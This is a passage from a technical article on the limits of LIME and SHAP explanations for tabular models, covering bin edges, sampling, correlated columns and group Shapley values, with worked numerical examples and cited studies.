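| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.92 | 1/3 |
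| 0.75 to 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

The slope is 2 everywhere, so raising x always raises the score, but the four coefficients differ and two are negative. Each coefficient compares its range with the others and does not measure the effect of a small increase in x. Someone who reads "x below 0.25: −1" may wrongly conclude that raising x would lower the score.

The negative sign also occurs without bins. For a linear model whose columns vary independently, KernelSHAP gives each column an attribution equal to its slope times the difference between the row's value and the column's average, so every x below 0.5 gets a negative attribution. But KernelSHAP's attribution rises steadily from −1 at x = 0 to −0.5 at x = 0.25, while LIME's stays at −1 over that range and then jumps to −1/3.

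LIME can also run without bins, fitting a line to the column values themselves. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) warns that binning can remove critical information about the model. It proves that without bins, LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear model if the columns are independent and normally distributed and the sample is large enough. As Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, a coefficient is in practice a slope per standard deviation, because the software rescales the columns. For f = 2x, that slope is about 0.58 for every row. The slope is harder to interpret for a curved function, because by default LIME centres its samples on the average of the training data, even when it explains a row far from that average.

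Bins can make the surrogate's fit much worse. A line fits f = 2x perfectly, but when all rows count equally, the binned surrogate has an R² of about 0.57 if the row being explained is in an outer bin and 0.06 if it is in a middle bin. Bins can improve the fit when the function is curved or stepped. Patel explained a random forest's predictions for 120 people in UCI Adult, a census dataset often used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. LIME's median R² was 0.545 without bins and 0.623 with them. A forest's output changes in steps, which bins may capture better than a line does. However, the two figures are not strictly comparable because LIME draws and weights its rows differently with and without bins.

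### What happens inside a bin and at its edges

The bins divide the space of possible rows into boxes, and LIME uses the explained row only to determine its box. All rows in one box therefore get the same explanation in the limit of many samples. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this with a kernel ridge regressor, a smooth non-linear model, trained on wine data. The explanations for one wine and an artificial one from the same box were indistinguishable apart from sampling noise.

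The surrogate also gives the same score everywhere in the box. In the example, it gives 0.25 for both x = 0.01 and x = 0.24, where the model gives 0.02 and 0.48. The coefficients therefore cannot add up to the model's score for every row, as Shapley values must.

This gives some stability, since small changes to a row usually leave it in the same box. If a change moves the row across an edge, the explanation can change abruptly. Moving x from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the score by only 0.04, but the coefficient goes from −1/3 to 1/3. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such jumps may explain why Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found LIME's explanations unstable for similar inputs. The jumps also make the position of the edges important.

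Binning hides differences between values in the same bin. Suppose an insurer's network gives a score of 1 to everyone over 42 and 0 to everyone else, and the third age bin runs from 36 to 48. Half the ages that LIME draws from this bin are over 42, so the average score there is 0.5, compared with 1/3 across the other bins. Customers aged 37 and 47 therefore both get a coefficient of about +0.17 for "age between 36 and 48". This is misleading for both, because the first customer's age kept the score at 0, while the second customer's age alone raised it to 1.

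LIME loses more information when it merges the remaining bins into a single zero. Sokol and Flach point out that boxes on either side of the explained one may belong to different classes, which the surrogate cannot tell apart. Suppose the average scores in the four bins are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, and the explained row is in the second. The other three average 0.5, so the coefficient is exactly zero. But moving down one bin would raise the score by 0.4, and moving up one would lower it by 0.4. A user who saw the zero would probably conclude that the column did not matter.

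### Columns drawn independently

LIME draws each column's value independently, no matter how strongly the columns are correlated in the training data. In a table of house sales, one artificial house in eight combines a floor area from the lowest quarter with a number of rooms from the highest, or the reverse. Hardly any real houses are like that, and the network did not learn how to score them from the training data. LIME's coefficients depend on these scores as much as on the scores for ordinary houses.

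Bins prevent one kind of unrealistic row, because the truncated Gaussian ends at the smallest and largest training values. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) sampled without that limit by adding independent random noise to five numerical columns of UCI Adult, much as LIME does when a user switches off the bins and centres the sampling on the explained row. In 72.86% of the resulting rows, at least one value was physically impossible, such as a negative capital gain. Noise that preserved the correlations between columns did no better, at 73.20%. Most people in the data have neither capital gains nor capital losses, so symmetric noise makes each of these values negative about half the time.

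Resampling complete rows from the training data near the explained row would avoid both problems, but it limits the sample to combinations of values already in that data. In a separate experiment on 250 rows of UCI Adult, Burger found that changing the sampling procedure changed the surrogate's coefficients without a comparable change in how well the surrogate predicted the model's output on held-out rows. A good fit is therefore not enough to show that the sampling was appropriate.

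### Coefficients that vanish

An earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), studied a modified LIME that weights artificial rows by their actual distance from the explained row. It applied this version to the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, in a table with eight other columns that the model ignores. At a bandwidth of 1, the coefficients for x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model depends equally strongly on both columns. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the coefficient for x₂ was zero.

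The default version of LIME does not have this problem with linear models. Garreau and von Luxburg's later paper shows that the bandwidth cancels out of LIME's coefficients for these models, so the values −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 for f = 2x hold at every bandwidth. The problem remains for non-linear models. With the wine regressor, one column's coefficient passed through zero and changed sign as the bandwidth widened. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large bandwidths and consider the default satisfactory.

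They also state that all coefficients approach zero as the bandwidth does. This cannot be true of the unpenalised regression in their theorem, because the coefficients of a linear model would then depend on the bandwidth after all. In LIME itself, the ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero, because at a very small bandwidth almost all the sample weights are close to zero and the penalty outweighs the data.

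Changing the number of bins can reduce a coefficient to zero, even for a linear model. For f = 2x with five bins instead of four, the middle bin runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Its average score is 1, the same as the overall average, so its coefficient is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a linear model of ten columns and a row whose values were near the middle of each column. Going from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero. A user could not tell from the output that the model relied on these columns.

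### What holds up

For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a column is the model's own coefficient multiplied by a number that depends only on the bins. This number is the average value in the explained row's bin minus the average value in the other bins. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on linear models with 10 and 20 columns, and LIME's coefficients clustered around the values given by this formula.

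However, the multiplier differs between columns. Two columns with the same slope and spread can get coefficients of 1 and 1/3 if the row is in an outer bin of one and a middle bin of the other. Ranking a row's columns by their LIME coefficients therefore does not rank them by slope, even for the simplest model.

If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per column, each coefficient depends only on its own column's function. If a system sums the outputs of two networks, each of its coefficients is the sum of the networks' corresponding coefficients. A small change in a model's output causes only a small change in its explanation.

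The most useful guarantee may be that a column the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero in the limit, however non-linear the model is. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a regressor that ignored the last six columns of the wine data. The coefficients for those columns were zero apart from sampling noise. The proof requires the columns to be sampled independently, so this unrealistic sampling has a benefit. If LIME preserved the correlation between floor area and number of rooms, a network that used only the number of rooms could appear to use floor area as well, because the bin for rooms gives only a range and floor area would help predict where in that range a house lies.

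The guarantee does not cover a column that the model uses only for other kinds of rows. *Regional Explanations* (2026) gives an example in which LIME assigned a non-zero coefficient to such a column. The limit formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a model with two columns gives a score of 1 when both values are in their top bins and 0 otherwise, and the explained row is in the top bin of the first column and the lowest bin of the second. Changing the first column alone would leave the score at 0. But a quarter of the artificial rows in the first column's top bin have a score of 1, and none of the other rows do, so the first column gets a coefficient of 0.25 when all rows count equally.

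Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect with a regression tree trained on a function that was flat except for one bump. Rows far from the bump still got a high coefficient for any column in which they were aligned with it. Garreau and von Luxburg consider this undesirable, but expect it to matter less in tables with many columns, where such alignments are rarer. In the example above, each additional column that must be in its top bin divides the coefficient by four.

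### From a bin back to a value

Many inputs can match the same mask over bins, whereas a mask over image segments determines a single input. A 1 means that the value falls in the explained row's bin, and a 0 means that it falls in one of the three others. LIME therefore has to choose a bin for each 0 and then a value inside every bin, and Sokol and Flach distinguish these two random draws. In a table with 12 columns, a typical mask has nine zeros and matches 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations of bins.

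The model f = 2x shows how much noise each of the two draws adds. With one column there are only two masks. For an image with a single segment, these would give the same two scores every time and two runs of LIME would agree exactly, but with bins the same mask gives a different score on nearly every draw. For a row in the lowest bin, the coefficient of −1 has a standard error of about 0.008 with 5,000 samples. About three quarters of the variance comes from the choice among the other bins, and the rest from the values inside the bins. This error is too small to matter here, but a table with many columns has more of this noise, and most of its coefficients are smaller. More samples reduce the noise, but they cannot make the surrogate exact while one mask stands for rows with different scores.

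Sokol and Flach also object that LIME reuses the same bins for every row. They compare this to segmenting one photograph and then applying the same outlines to unrelated photographs. Some other software avoids this reuse. Garreau and von Luxburg mention localModel, which chooses bins separately for each explained row, and iml, which uses no bins.

Sampling the original columns avoids the random mapping, and is possible for tables but not for images. The network scores complete rows, and the program then works out which bins their values fall into, so it never has to turn a zero back into a value. Sokol and Flach recommend this order, but note that mask sampling starts from the explained row, whereas a sampler for the original columns has to be designed to stay close to it.

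## How bin edges change the importance a column appears to have

Suppose an insurer's network scores customers aged 40 to 60 as 1 and everyone else as 0, and the sampled ages are spread evenly between 20 and 80. One customer, aged 35, scores 0. If an analyst describes this customer's age with a single yes-or-no unit, the surrogate's coefficient is the average score of people for whom the answer is yes minus the average score of the others.

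| Unit that describes the customer | Average score inside | Average score outside | Coefficient | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age under 40 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Age under 60 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| Age outside 40 to 60 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Moving the bin edge from 40 to 60 reverses the coefficient's sign, although the network, the customer and the sample stay the same. Both coefficients are correct, because people under 40 score lower on average than people over 40, and people under 60 score higher on average than people over 60. The surrogate's fit doesn't help in choosing between the two coefficients, because R² is 0.25 for both.

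The unit in the last row joins two separate ranges. Sokol and Flach recommend joining ranges when it makes an explanation easier to understand. This unit reproduces the network perfectly, but an analyst would have to know how the network treats age before choosing it.

### What the regression keeps

The coefficients also depend on how many sampled rows fall in each range. If three quarters of the sampled customers over 40 were over 60, the average score for those over 40 would be 0.25, and the coefficient for "under 40" would shrink from −0.5 to −0.25.

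Sokol and Flach worked this out for a table with two columns, using ordinary least squares without LIME's penalty or closeness weights. As before, a row matches in a column if its value is in the explained row's bin. Written out, the surrogate's constant φ₀ and its coefficients φ₁ and φ₂ solve three equations:

A = φ₀ + p₁φ₁ + p₂φ₂

A₁ = φ₀ + φ₁ + s₂φ₂

A₂ = φ₀ + s₁φ₁ + φ₂

A is the average score of all sampled rows, and A₁ and A₂ are the averages of the rows that match in column 1 and in column 2. The share of all sampled rows that match is p₁ in column 1 and p₂ in column 2. Among the rows that match in column 1, s₂ is the share that also match in column 2. Among the rows that match in column 2, s₁ is the share that also match in column 1. If matches in the two columns are independent, s₁ = p₁ and s₂ = p₂, and the equations give φ₁ = (A₁ − A)/(1 − p₁). With p equally likely bins, this is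 the limit formula for LIME's quantile bins.

These equations use only averages and shares, so the surrogate does not show where the network's answer changes (the decision boundary). A network that gave a score of 1 to customers aged 50 to 70 instead of 40 to 60 would produce the same coefficient of −0.5 for "age under 40".

When columns interact, the share of sampled rows that match in one column affects the coefficient of the other. Suppose a network gives a score of 1 to rows that match in both columns and 0 to all others. If half the sampled rows match in each column, independently, both coefficients are 0.5. If the share that match in column 2 rises to three quarters, the coefficient of column 1 rises to 0.75, although neither the network nor the bins of column 1 have changed. In LIME this can happen unintentionally. When a column has tied quartiles and ends up with two bins instead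 of four, sampled rows match in it half the time instead of a quarter.

In a surrogate that fits a constant, as LIME's does, rows matching in neither column affect every coefficient because they enter the average A. Sokol and Flach say that these rows can influence only the constant, which is not right for such a surrogate. In the insurance example, the non-matching customers are the entire comparison group.

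Their broader conclusion is better supported. They drew two grids over the same toy data, one based on the density of the points and the other on the model's class boundary, and showed that both can produce the same coefficients. Bins that follow the boundary therefore don't guarantee a better explanation if a linear surrogate merges all but one of them.

They also conclude that more than three bins per column bring little benefit, since the edges that matter most are the two on either side of the explained value. For a fixed sample, no other edge has any effect. LIME's sample changes with the edges, however, because LIME draws every bin equally often. Suppose it cuts age at 40 and 60. The two bins above 40 have average scores of 1 and 0, and the 35-year-old customer's coefficient is −0.5. If the upper edge moves from 60 to 50, the customer's bin stays the same, but the averages of the other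 two become 1 and 1/3, and the coefficient becomes −0.67.

### Edges that miss a tree's splits

Decision trees are good test cases because their cut points are known. A regression tree gives the same output everywhere in a leaf, and each leaf is a box defined by ranges of the columns. Garreau and von Luxburg derived LIME's coefficients for a single leaf. LIME's coefficients for a sum of models equal the sum of its coefficients for each model, so the result extends to whole trees and random forests.

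Suppose LIME divides each of a model's two columns into four bins, and one leaf with an output of 1 lies inside a single box of the resulting grid. Let s be the share of the sampled rows in that box that fall in the leaf. When all rows have equal weight, a column's coefficient is s/4 if the explained row is in the leaf's bin for that column, and −s/12 if it is not.

For example, suppose the values in both columns are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the tree outputs 1 only when both values are above 0.8. LIME cuts each column at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so s is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if values are drawn evenly within each bin. For a row whose second value is 0.1, the first column's coefficient is +0.16 if the first value is 0.76 and −0.05 if it is 0.74. The tree outputs 0 in both cases, and changing the first value alone could not raise the output.

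The sign changes at 0.75, where LIME has a bin edge but the tree doesn't split. Moving LIME's edge to 0.8, where the tree does split, removes the difference between the two rows. Both then get a coefficient of about −0.07, even though the column has no effect on its own at that point, because LIME still averages over rows far from the one being explained.

Garreau and von Luxburg divided each column into ten bins and found similar artefacts with a smooth model that responds only near one point. A neural network with such a localised response could therefore produce these artefacts too. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that weights based on more than the number of matching bins might help.

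### Age in census data

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, used US census data from Virginia to measure the effect of binning. Their models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 and were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, not neural networks.

For one person, age had a SHAP weight of 0.99 and was the most important feature. The researchers then divided age into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each person's age with the median age in its range. The weight of age fell to 0.37 and its rank fell to fifth, although the model had not changed. Another passage of the paper gives the original weight as −0.59, so the change in rank is more reliable than the change in weight. Both explanations added up to the model's decision, so checking the total would not have revealed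 the difference.

A hypothetical example in the paper suggests why this happens. Of four loan applicants aged 30, 40, 40 and 50, only one is 30, but three are under 50. SHAP compares a person with a background sample, so a description that fits most of the sample contributes little.

Patel identified a complication in this kind of experiment: putting bins in front of a fixed model is exactly equivalent to explaining the original model for a person with a slightly different age, against a background whose ages have also changed. This is because KernelSHAP scores a mask by building a row from some of the person's values and some values from a background row, and binning age before or after this step gives the same row. With 12 bins, a person's age can move by only a few years, but that can be enough to cross a threshold where a tree model's output jumps.

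Hwang and colleagues found that the rank of age moved by as many as 20 positions for some people in the dataset. When age had been the most important feature, it often dropped by three to five positions. They trained a new model for each binning, so these shifts reflect both the new bins and the new model. Age became more important on average when it was split into more, narrower ranges, as one would expect when a model can use finer detail.

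The figure of 20 also depends on how the researchers counted features. The dataset has only eight columns, so age could move at most seven positions if each column counted once. But they split every categorical column into a separate yes-or-no feature for each category, which makes the ranking much longer and fills it with features with small attributions, whose ranks change easily.

Patel kept each categorical column whole and found much steadier rankings on UCI Adult. The study held the random forest fixed and divided age into 3, 5 or 10 ranges of equal width or equal count. The median correlation between the rankings before and after binning was above 0.979 in every case, and the three most important columns were usually the same.

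The size of the attribution for age was less stable. Patel ran KernelSHAP repeatedly on unbinned ages to measure its random variation. The typical change caused by binning was between 2.4 and 59 times the typical change between repeated runs. Depending on the binning, between 45% and 94% of people kept the same predicted class but had a change in the attribution for age that was larger than 95% of the changes between repeated runs.

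LIME's coefficient for age changed by more than its random variation in only two of the six binnings. Patel had switched off LIME's internal bins for this comparison, since they would have divided age even in the unbinned condition. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats, and that much noise can hide a real effect, so the result doesn't show that LIME is more robust. LIME's R² stayed almost constant even where its coefficients changed.

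Hwang and colleagues also show that people can choose a representation deliberately to make a model's use of a protected characteristic look unimportant.

### Other ways to set the edges

Sampling the original columns before binning them avoids LIME's random mapping from bins back to column values. It also means that moving a bin edge doesn't change which rows the network scores, although the coefficients still depend on how densely the sample covers each range. The sampled rows must be close to the explained row but include some that the model treats differently, because no choice of bins can produce a useful surrogate if every row gets the same prediction. Sokol and colleagues compared several samplers by generating 150 points around one flower in the Iris dataset, a small collection of flower measurements, and found that some had trouble finding the nearest decision boundary.

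A decision tree can set the edges according to where the model's output changes. The LIME package includes such a method, though Sokol and Flach wrote that they knew of none in the literature on explanations. According to *Cutpurse* (2026), LIME's entropy option fits a small decision tree to each column using class labels, which can be the model's own predictions. In the insurance example, such a tree would cut age at 40 and 60. Because each tree is fitted to only one column, the fitting doesn't favor cuts that matter only in combination with another column. It also breaks ties at random, so the edges can vary between runs.

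Fitting one tree to all the columns together avoids the first of these problems. Sokol and Flach compared the boxes formed by quartile bins with the leaves of such trees on four datasets, measuring how uniform the outcomes were in each box or leaf. On Boston house prices, a tree with 80 leaves gave more uniform outcomes than 441 boxes, and on a diabetes dataset, a tree with 224 leaves did better than 428 boxes. The comparison favours the trees, because they were trained to maximise this uniformity and scored on their training data. It also used the true outcomes, not a model's predictions. Even so, the trees needed far fewer groups, because a tree splits the data only where doing so makes the outcomes more uniform.

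If the tree also serves as the surrogate, no bins have to be merged into a single "outside". Sokol and colleagues tried this on a random forest trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points, one red and one blue. A linear surrogate without bins misclassified part of the red crescent. A tree fitted to the same area gave usable conditions, such as blue when the horizontal value is at most 0.265 or the vertical value is above 0.609. A tree can only cut parallel to the axes, so it needs many cuts to follow a diagonal boundary.

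Sokol and Flach favour fitting the bin edges separately for each explained row, as localModel does, because no single set of bins can follow a complicated boundary well everywhere. In their experiments, they fitted each local set of bins using only rows whose distance from the explained row was at most 30% of the largest distance between any two rows in the dataset. But separate edges make explanations hard to compare. If one customer's explanation uses the bin "age 30 to 38" and another's uses "age 34 to 51", a difference between their coefficients may come from the customers or from the ranges.

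RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu published in 2008, uses whole rules as its units. According to Sokol and Flach, it trains a random forest, extracts rules from the trees and fits a linear model to yes-or-no features that record which rules a row satisfies. A rule such as "age over 42 and income under $30,000" can express an interaction that separate bins for age and income cannot. But the rules overlap, and when two of them nearly always apply to the same rows, the data provide little basis for dividing the credit between them.

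Thresholds already used in the field, such as a legal age limit or a clinical definition of fever, are the easiest bin edges to understand and stay the same from one model to the next. They also suit the questions a doctor or regulator is likely to ask. But if the network's output changes at some other value, a wide bin can hide the change, much as coarse segments hid the identification codes on scanned documents.

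Explanations that don't use bins can also misrepresent a column's importance. A straight line fitted to the insurance example over all ages has a slope of zero, because the scores rise at 40 and fall at 60. KernelSHAP gives the 35-year-old's age an attribution of −0.33, which is the person's score of 0 minus the average score of 1/3. That attribution depends on which people are in the background sample, and it doesn't show that the score would rise at 40.

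### What to report with the coefficient

Patel notes that when analysts present an explanation, they rarely record how they represented the columns it depends on. A binned explanation should at least give the bin edges, the rule that set them and how the rows were sampled. It should also state whether the model received the original values or one stand-in value per bin, and whether it was retrained on binned data. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits of machine learning systems cover such data-engineering decisions as well as the model.

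The average score in every bin is more informative than the coefficient alone. For the 35-year-old, the averages are 0 under 40, 1 from 40 to 60 and 0 above 60, which explains both the −0.5 and the +0.5 in the opening example. LIME has already scored the sampled rows and recorded their bins, so it can compute these averages without running the network again. The averages still hide changes within a bin, and because they are taken over all other columns, they can also hide interactions with those columns.

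An analyst should repeat the explanation with the edges moved slightly and with a different number of bins, and compare the resulting changes with the variation between repeated runs on the same bins. If a coefficient changes sign when an edge moves by a year or two, the report should give both results.

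## Treating correlated columns as one group

Many tables have two columns that record nearly the same thing. The bike-rental data that *shapr* uses as an example have one column for air temperature and another for how warm the air feels. Suppose, for simplicity, that both columns have an average of 0 and always take the same value. Networks that compute 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂ would make the same prediction for every real day. When both columns are 1, all three output 2, but KernelSHAP gives the columns attributions of 2 and 0 for the first network, 1 and 1 for the second, and 3 and −1 for the third.

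These networks all fit the training data equally well. Which one training produces depends on accidents such as the random starting weights, so the division of credit is arbitrary. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* that this causes trouble for companies that retrain a model regularly, because the explanations can change a lot while the predictions barely change.

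The differences come from unrealistic rows, like LIME's artificial houses with a large floor area and few rooms. KernelSHAP can combine an air temperature of 30 °C with the felt temperature of a freezing day, and the three networks make different predictions for such a day.

Correlated columns also lower each other's attributions. If five columns carry the same information and each gets 0.08, all five rank below an unrelated column with 0.2, although together they contribute 0.4. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that a top-ten list can omit all of these columns even though it would include them as a group.

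### Two ways to fill in a missing column

Let S be the columns that a mask keeps, x_S their values in the explained row, and X_R the remaining columns. KernelSHAP fills in the remaining columns independently of the kept ones, with values from random training rows:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Conditional filling draws only values that fit the kept ones:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

With conditional filling, if the mask keeps an air temperature of 30 °C, the felt temperatures come from hot days. According to *shapr*, Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the conditional average, but their method estimates the average under independent filling. *shapr* calls the attributions from independent filling marginal Shapley values and those from conditional filling conditional Shapley values, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses "interventional" for independent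 filling and "observational" for conditional filling.

With conditional filling, both temperature columns get an attribution of 1 for all three networks. Either temperature is enough to predict an output of 2, so whichever column comes first gets the full 2 and the other adds nothing. The explanation is therefore the same whichever of the three networks training produces. However, x₂ gets half the credit even when the network computes 2x₁ and doesn't use x₂.

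Miroshnikov and colleagues repeat the common recommendation to use conditional filling for scientific questions about the data and independent filling to explain the model itself. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's network uses a particular column therefore needs independent filling, even though it creates unrealistic rows. Inpainting a removed image segment is a form of conditional filling and has a similar drawback.

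Conditional filling also requires an estimate of how the columns depend on each other, for every mask. Aas and colleagues tried four approaches:

1. They assumed that all columns follow a joint normal distribution.
2. They kept each column's own distribution and used the normal distribution only for the dependence between columns (a Gaussian copula).
3. They took values from the training rows, giving more weight to rows that resemble the explained row in the kept columns.
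4. They used the weighted training rows for masks that keep up to three columns, and one of the first two approaches for all other masks, because few training rows are similar in many columns at once.

In a simulation with ten skewed columns and a gradient-boosted tree model, the attributions had an average error of 1.182 with independent filling and 0.199 with the best version of the combined approach. With three normally distributed columns and a linear model, independent filling did worse than every alternative once the correlation exceeded 0.05. But the researchers measured errors against the true conditional Shapley values, which independent filling does not estimate when columns are correlated. The results therefore show which method best approximates conditional values, but don't settle which kind of value a user should want.

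### The group as a single player

Suppose a mask can only keep or replace both temperature columns together. The pair then gets an attribution of 2 for all three networks, with either kind of filling. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, turn this into a general method. They divide the M columns into G groups and apply the Shapley formula to the groups. The attribution of group A is

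φ_A = Σ_T [ |T|! (G − |T| − 1)! / G! ] × [ v(T ∪ A) − v(T) ]

where T runs over all sets of the other groups, and |T| is the number of groups in T, regardless of how many columns they contain.

Combining M columns into G groups reduces the number of masks from 2^M to 2^G. Fifty columns have about 10¹⁵ masks, while five groups have 32. Conditional filling needs an estimated distribution for each mask, so grouping also reduces the number of distributions to estimate. By default, *shapr* evaluates every mask when there are five or fewer groups.

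Miroshnikov and colleagues proved that independent and conditional filling give the same group attributions when the groups are statistically independent. Masking whole groups then never separates columns that depend on each other, so independent filling also produces realistic rows. Real groups are seldom completely independent, so the two sets of attributions usually differ somewhat.

Grouping is also useful for categorical columns, which many models receive as a set of yes-or-no columns, one per category. Jullum and colleagues suggest making each set a group, so that the explanation has one number for marital status instead of one for "married", one for "single" and so on. Filling in the grouped columns together, rather than independently, also avoids creating a person who is both married and single.

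### Adding up the columns gives a different number

A simpler approach is to compute an attribution for each column and add these up within each group, as Aas and colleagues did. The sum can differ from the attribution the group receives when it is treated as a single player. Suppose a network outputs 1 only if columns 1, 2 and 3 all keep their values, and 0 otherwise. Each column has a Shapley value of 1/3, as with the detector that needed three segments, so columns 1 and 2 add up to 2/3. If columns 1 and 2 form one group, there are only two players, the group and column 3. Both are necessary, so each gets 1/2.

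The general rule follows from writing v(S) as a sum of interactions:

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ d(T), summed over all non-empty sets T of columns inside S

Here d(T) is what the columns in T contribute together, beyond what all smaller subsets of T contribute. For a single column, d(T) is that column's own effect. The Shapley value divides each d(T) equally among the columns in T. When groups are the players, d(T) contributes only when every group with a column in T is present, so the Shapley value divides it equally among those groups.

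| Columns in the interaction | Group A's share, adding up columns | Group A's share as one player |
|---|---|---|
| two in A | 1 | 1 |
| one in A, one in B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| two in A, one in B | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| three in A, one in B | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| two in A, two in B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| two in A, one in B, one in C | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The two calculations therefore always give the same result for effects of single columns and interactions between two columns, but they can differ when an interaction involves three or more.

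Jullum and colleagues proved that the calculations agree if the groups are independent and the network's output is a sum of separate functions, one per group. Such a sum excludes every interaction between groups, which is stricter than necessary, and they acknowledge that their conditions are not required.

The interactions in this rule are those in v(S), so they depend on how the missing columns are filled in as well as on the model. Miroshnikov and colleagues give an example with three columns that each average 0. The model multiplies x₂ by x₃ and doesn't use x₁, which is correlated with x₂. If x₂ = x₃ = 1 and the value of x₁ suggests that x₂ is about 0.6, treating columns 1 and 2 as one player and column 3 as another gives each player 0.5. Treating each column as its own player, with conditional filling, gives columns 1 and 2 a total of 0.4 and column 3 gets 0.6. The results differ because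 x₁ partly reveals x₂, which creates an interaction among all three columns even though the model multiplies only two. With independent filling, both calculations give 0.5 to columns 1 and 2 together and 0.5 to column 3.

### Simulations and two datasets

Jullum and colleagues compared the two calculations on ten simulated columns, using conditional filling throughout. They set the correlation between columns to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9, and divided the columns into three groups (of four, four and two) or five pairs. They scaled each model's output to a standard deviation of 1, then averaged the absolute difference between the two group attributions over 100 test rows.

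For linear models, the difference was close to zero without correlation, even when the models included products of columns from different groups, as the splitting rule predicts for pairs. The difference grew with the correlation, even in a model with no products, because a column adds less information when a correlated one is already known. The difference was larger with three groups than with five. In another experiment, columns in the same group had a correlation of 0.87, and the difference stayed small as long as the correlation between groups was low.

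In a non-linear model with terms such as x₁x₅ + x₁x₅² + x₅x₁², the difference was large even when the columns were uncorrelated, even though the two calculations should have agreed exactly because each term involves only two columns. Sampling noise seems an unlikely cause, because this difference did not appear in a model with the same kind of terms inside groups. Until someone reproduces the result, it should not count as evidence that non-linear pairs make the calculations differ.

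Their real example is a random forest that predicts whether a car-insurance customer will make a claim, based on 23 columns for 10,302 customers. Its AUC was 0.815, so it ranked a random customer with a claim above a random customer without one 81.5% of the time. Its average predicted probability of a claim was 0.273. The researchers formed three groups of columns (personal information, track record and car), so each explanation needed only eight masks.

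For a single mother of four with two children who drive and a 27-mile commute, personal information raised the prediction most. For a 37-year-old father with ten penalty points and a previously revoked licence, the track record raised it most. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowered the prediction, while the track record and, to a lesser extent, the car raised it. All three groups lowered the prediction for a 50-year-old woman with a minivan and no claims. These explanations are plausible, but they were not checked in any other way, and a plausible explanation could still misdescribe the forest.

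Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, in *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, applied the method to a much wider table, with measurements of 22,283 genes for 127 people, 85 of whom had an inflammatory bowel disease. They used 50 published gene sets as groups and dropped the genes outside them, which left 6,965 genes. A logistic regression trained on 100 people used 45 genes from 23 of the sets, and it perfectly separated the sick from the healthy among the other 27 people. Even 23 groups have more than 8 million masks, so they sampled 5,000. The example shows the calculation is feasible at this scale, although a reader could have inspected this model's 45 weights directly.

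### Choosing the groups

Columns can be grouped by meaning, as in the insurance example, or by correlation. Aas and colleagues measured correlation with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of rows that two columns rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. They defined the distance between two columns as 1 − |τ|, and the distance between two clusters as the largest distance between a column in one and a column in the other. They then repeatedly merged the two closest clusters.

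Aas and colleagues applied this to a gradient-boosted tree model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 columns, which summarize six daily bank-account series with values such as the average or maximum balance. They clustered the columns into 12 groups and summed the single-column attributions in each. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted probability most with conditional filling lowered it most with independent filling. Group attributions computed by summing single-column attributions can therefore still depend heavily on the filling method. Aas and colleagues consider the conditional result more trustworthy because of their simulations, but those simulations used conditional values as the ground truth.

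Correlation can also miss strong relationships. Miroshnikov and colleagues simulated seven columns in three independent groups. The first group contained x and noisy versions of x², sin x and x/2, the second contained the two coordinates of points on a noisy circle, and the third contained a single column. Clustering by ordinary correlation joined only x and x/2. Clustering by a measure based on mutual information (how much knowing one column reduces uncertainty about another) recovered all three groups.

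In their later paper, Jullum and colleagues prefer groups based on meaning, because people find it hard to learn anything from a cluster with no practical interpretation. But such groups can depend on each other. An insurance customer's income is in the personal information group and the car's value is in another, yet richer people tend to buy more expensive cars, so it matters again how absent values are filled in.

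No grouping is correct in general, and Jullum and colleagues suggest explaining the same prediction with several. But Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, warn against comparing scores between groupings, because regrouping the columns changes the game to which the Shapley formula is applied. Suppose a network outputs 1 if ten columns all keep their values and 0 otherwise. Each column gets 0.1. If an analyst merges nine of them, the merged group and the tenth column each get 0.5. The nine columns' total has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5, and the tenth column's score is five times as large, although the network has not changed. An analyst could exploit this to make a set of columns look less important, much as Hwang and colleagues showed for bins.

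### What a group's score hides

In the insurance example, the personal information group includes gender, marital status and distance to work. A large attribution for the group does not show which of these mattered, and two columns with opposite effects can cancel out. Naudot and colleagues add that a group can score high either because its members have a strong joint effect or because several are important individually.

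This can make group scores unsuitable for some legal purposes. Miroshnikov and colleagues mention that US lenders must send applicants they turn down a notice explaining which attributes contributed to the decision. A group name like "personal information" would tell an applicant very little. One solution is to keep the few columns of particular interest separate and group the rest, as Jullum and colleagues suggest.

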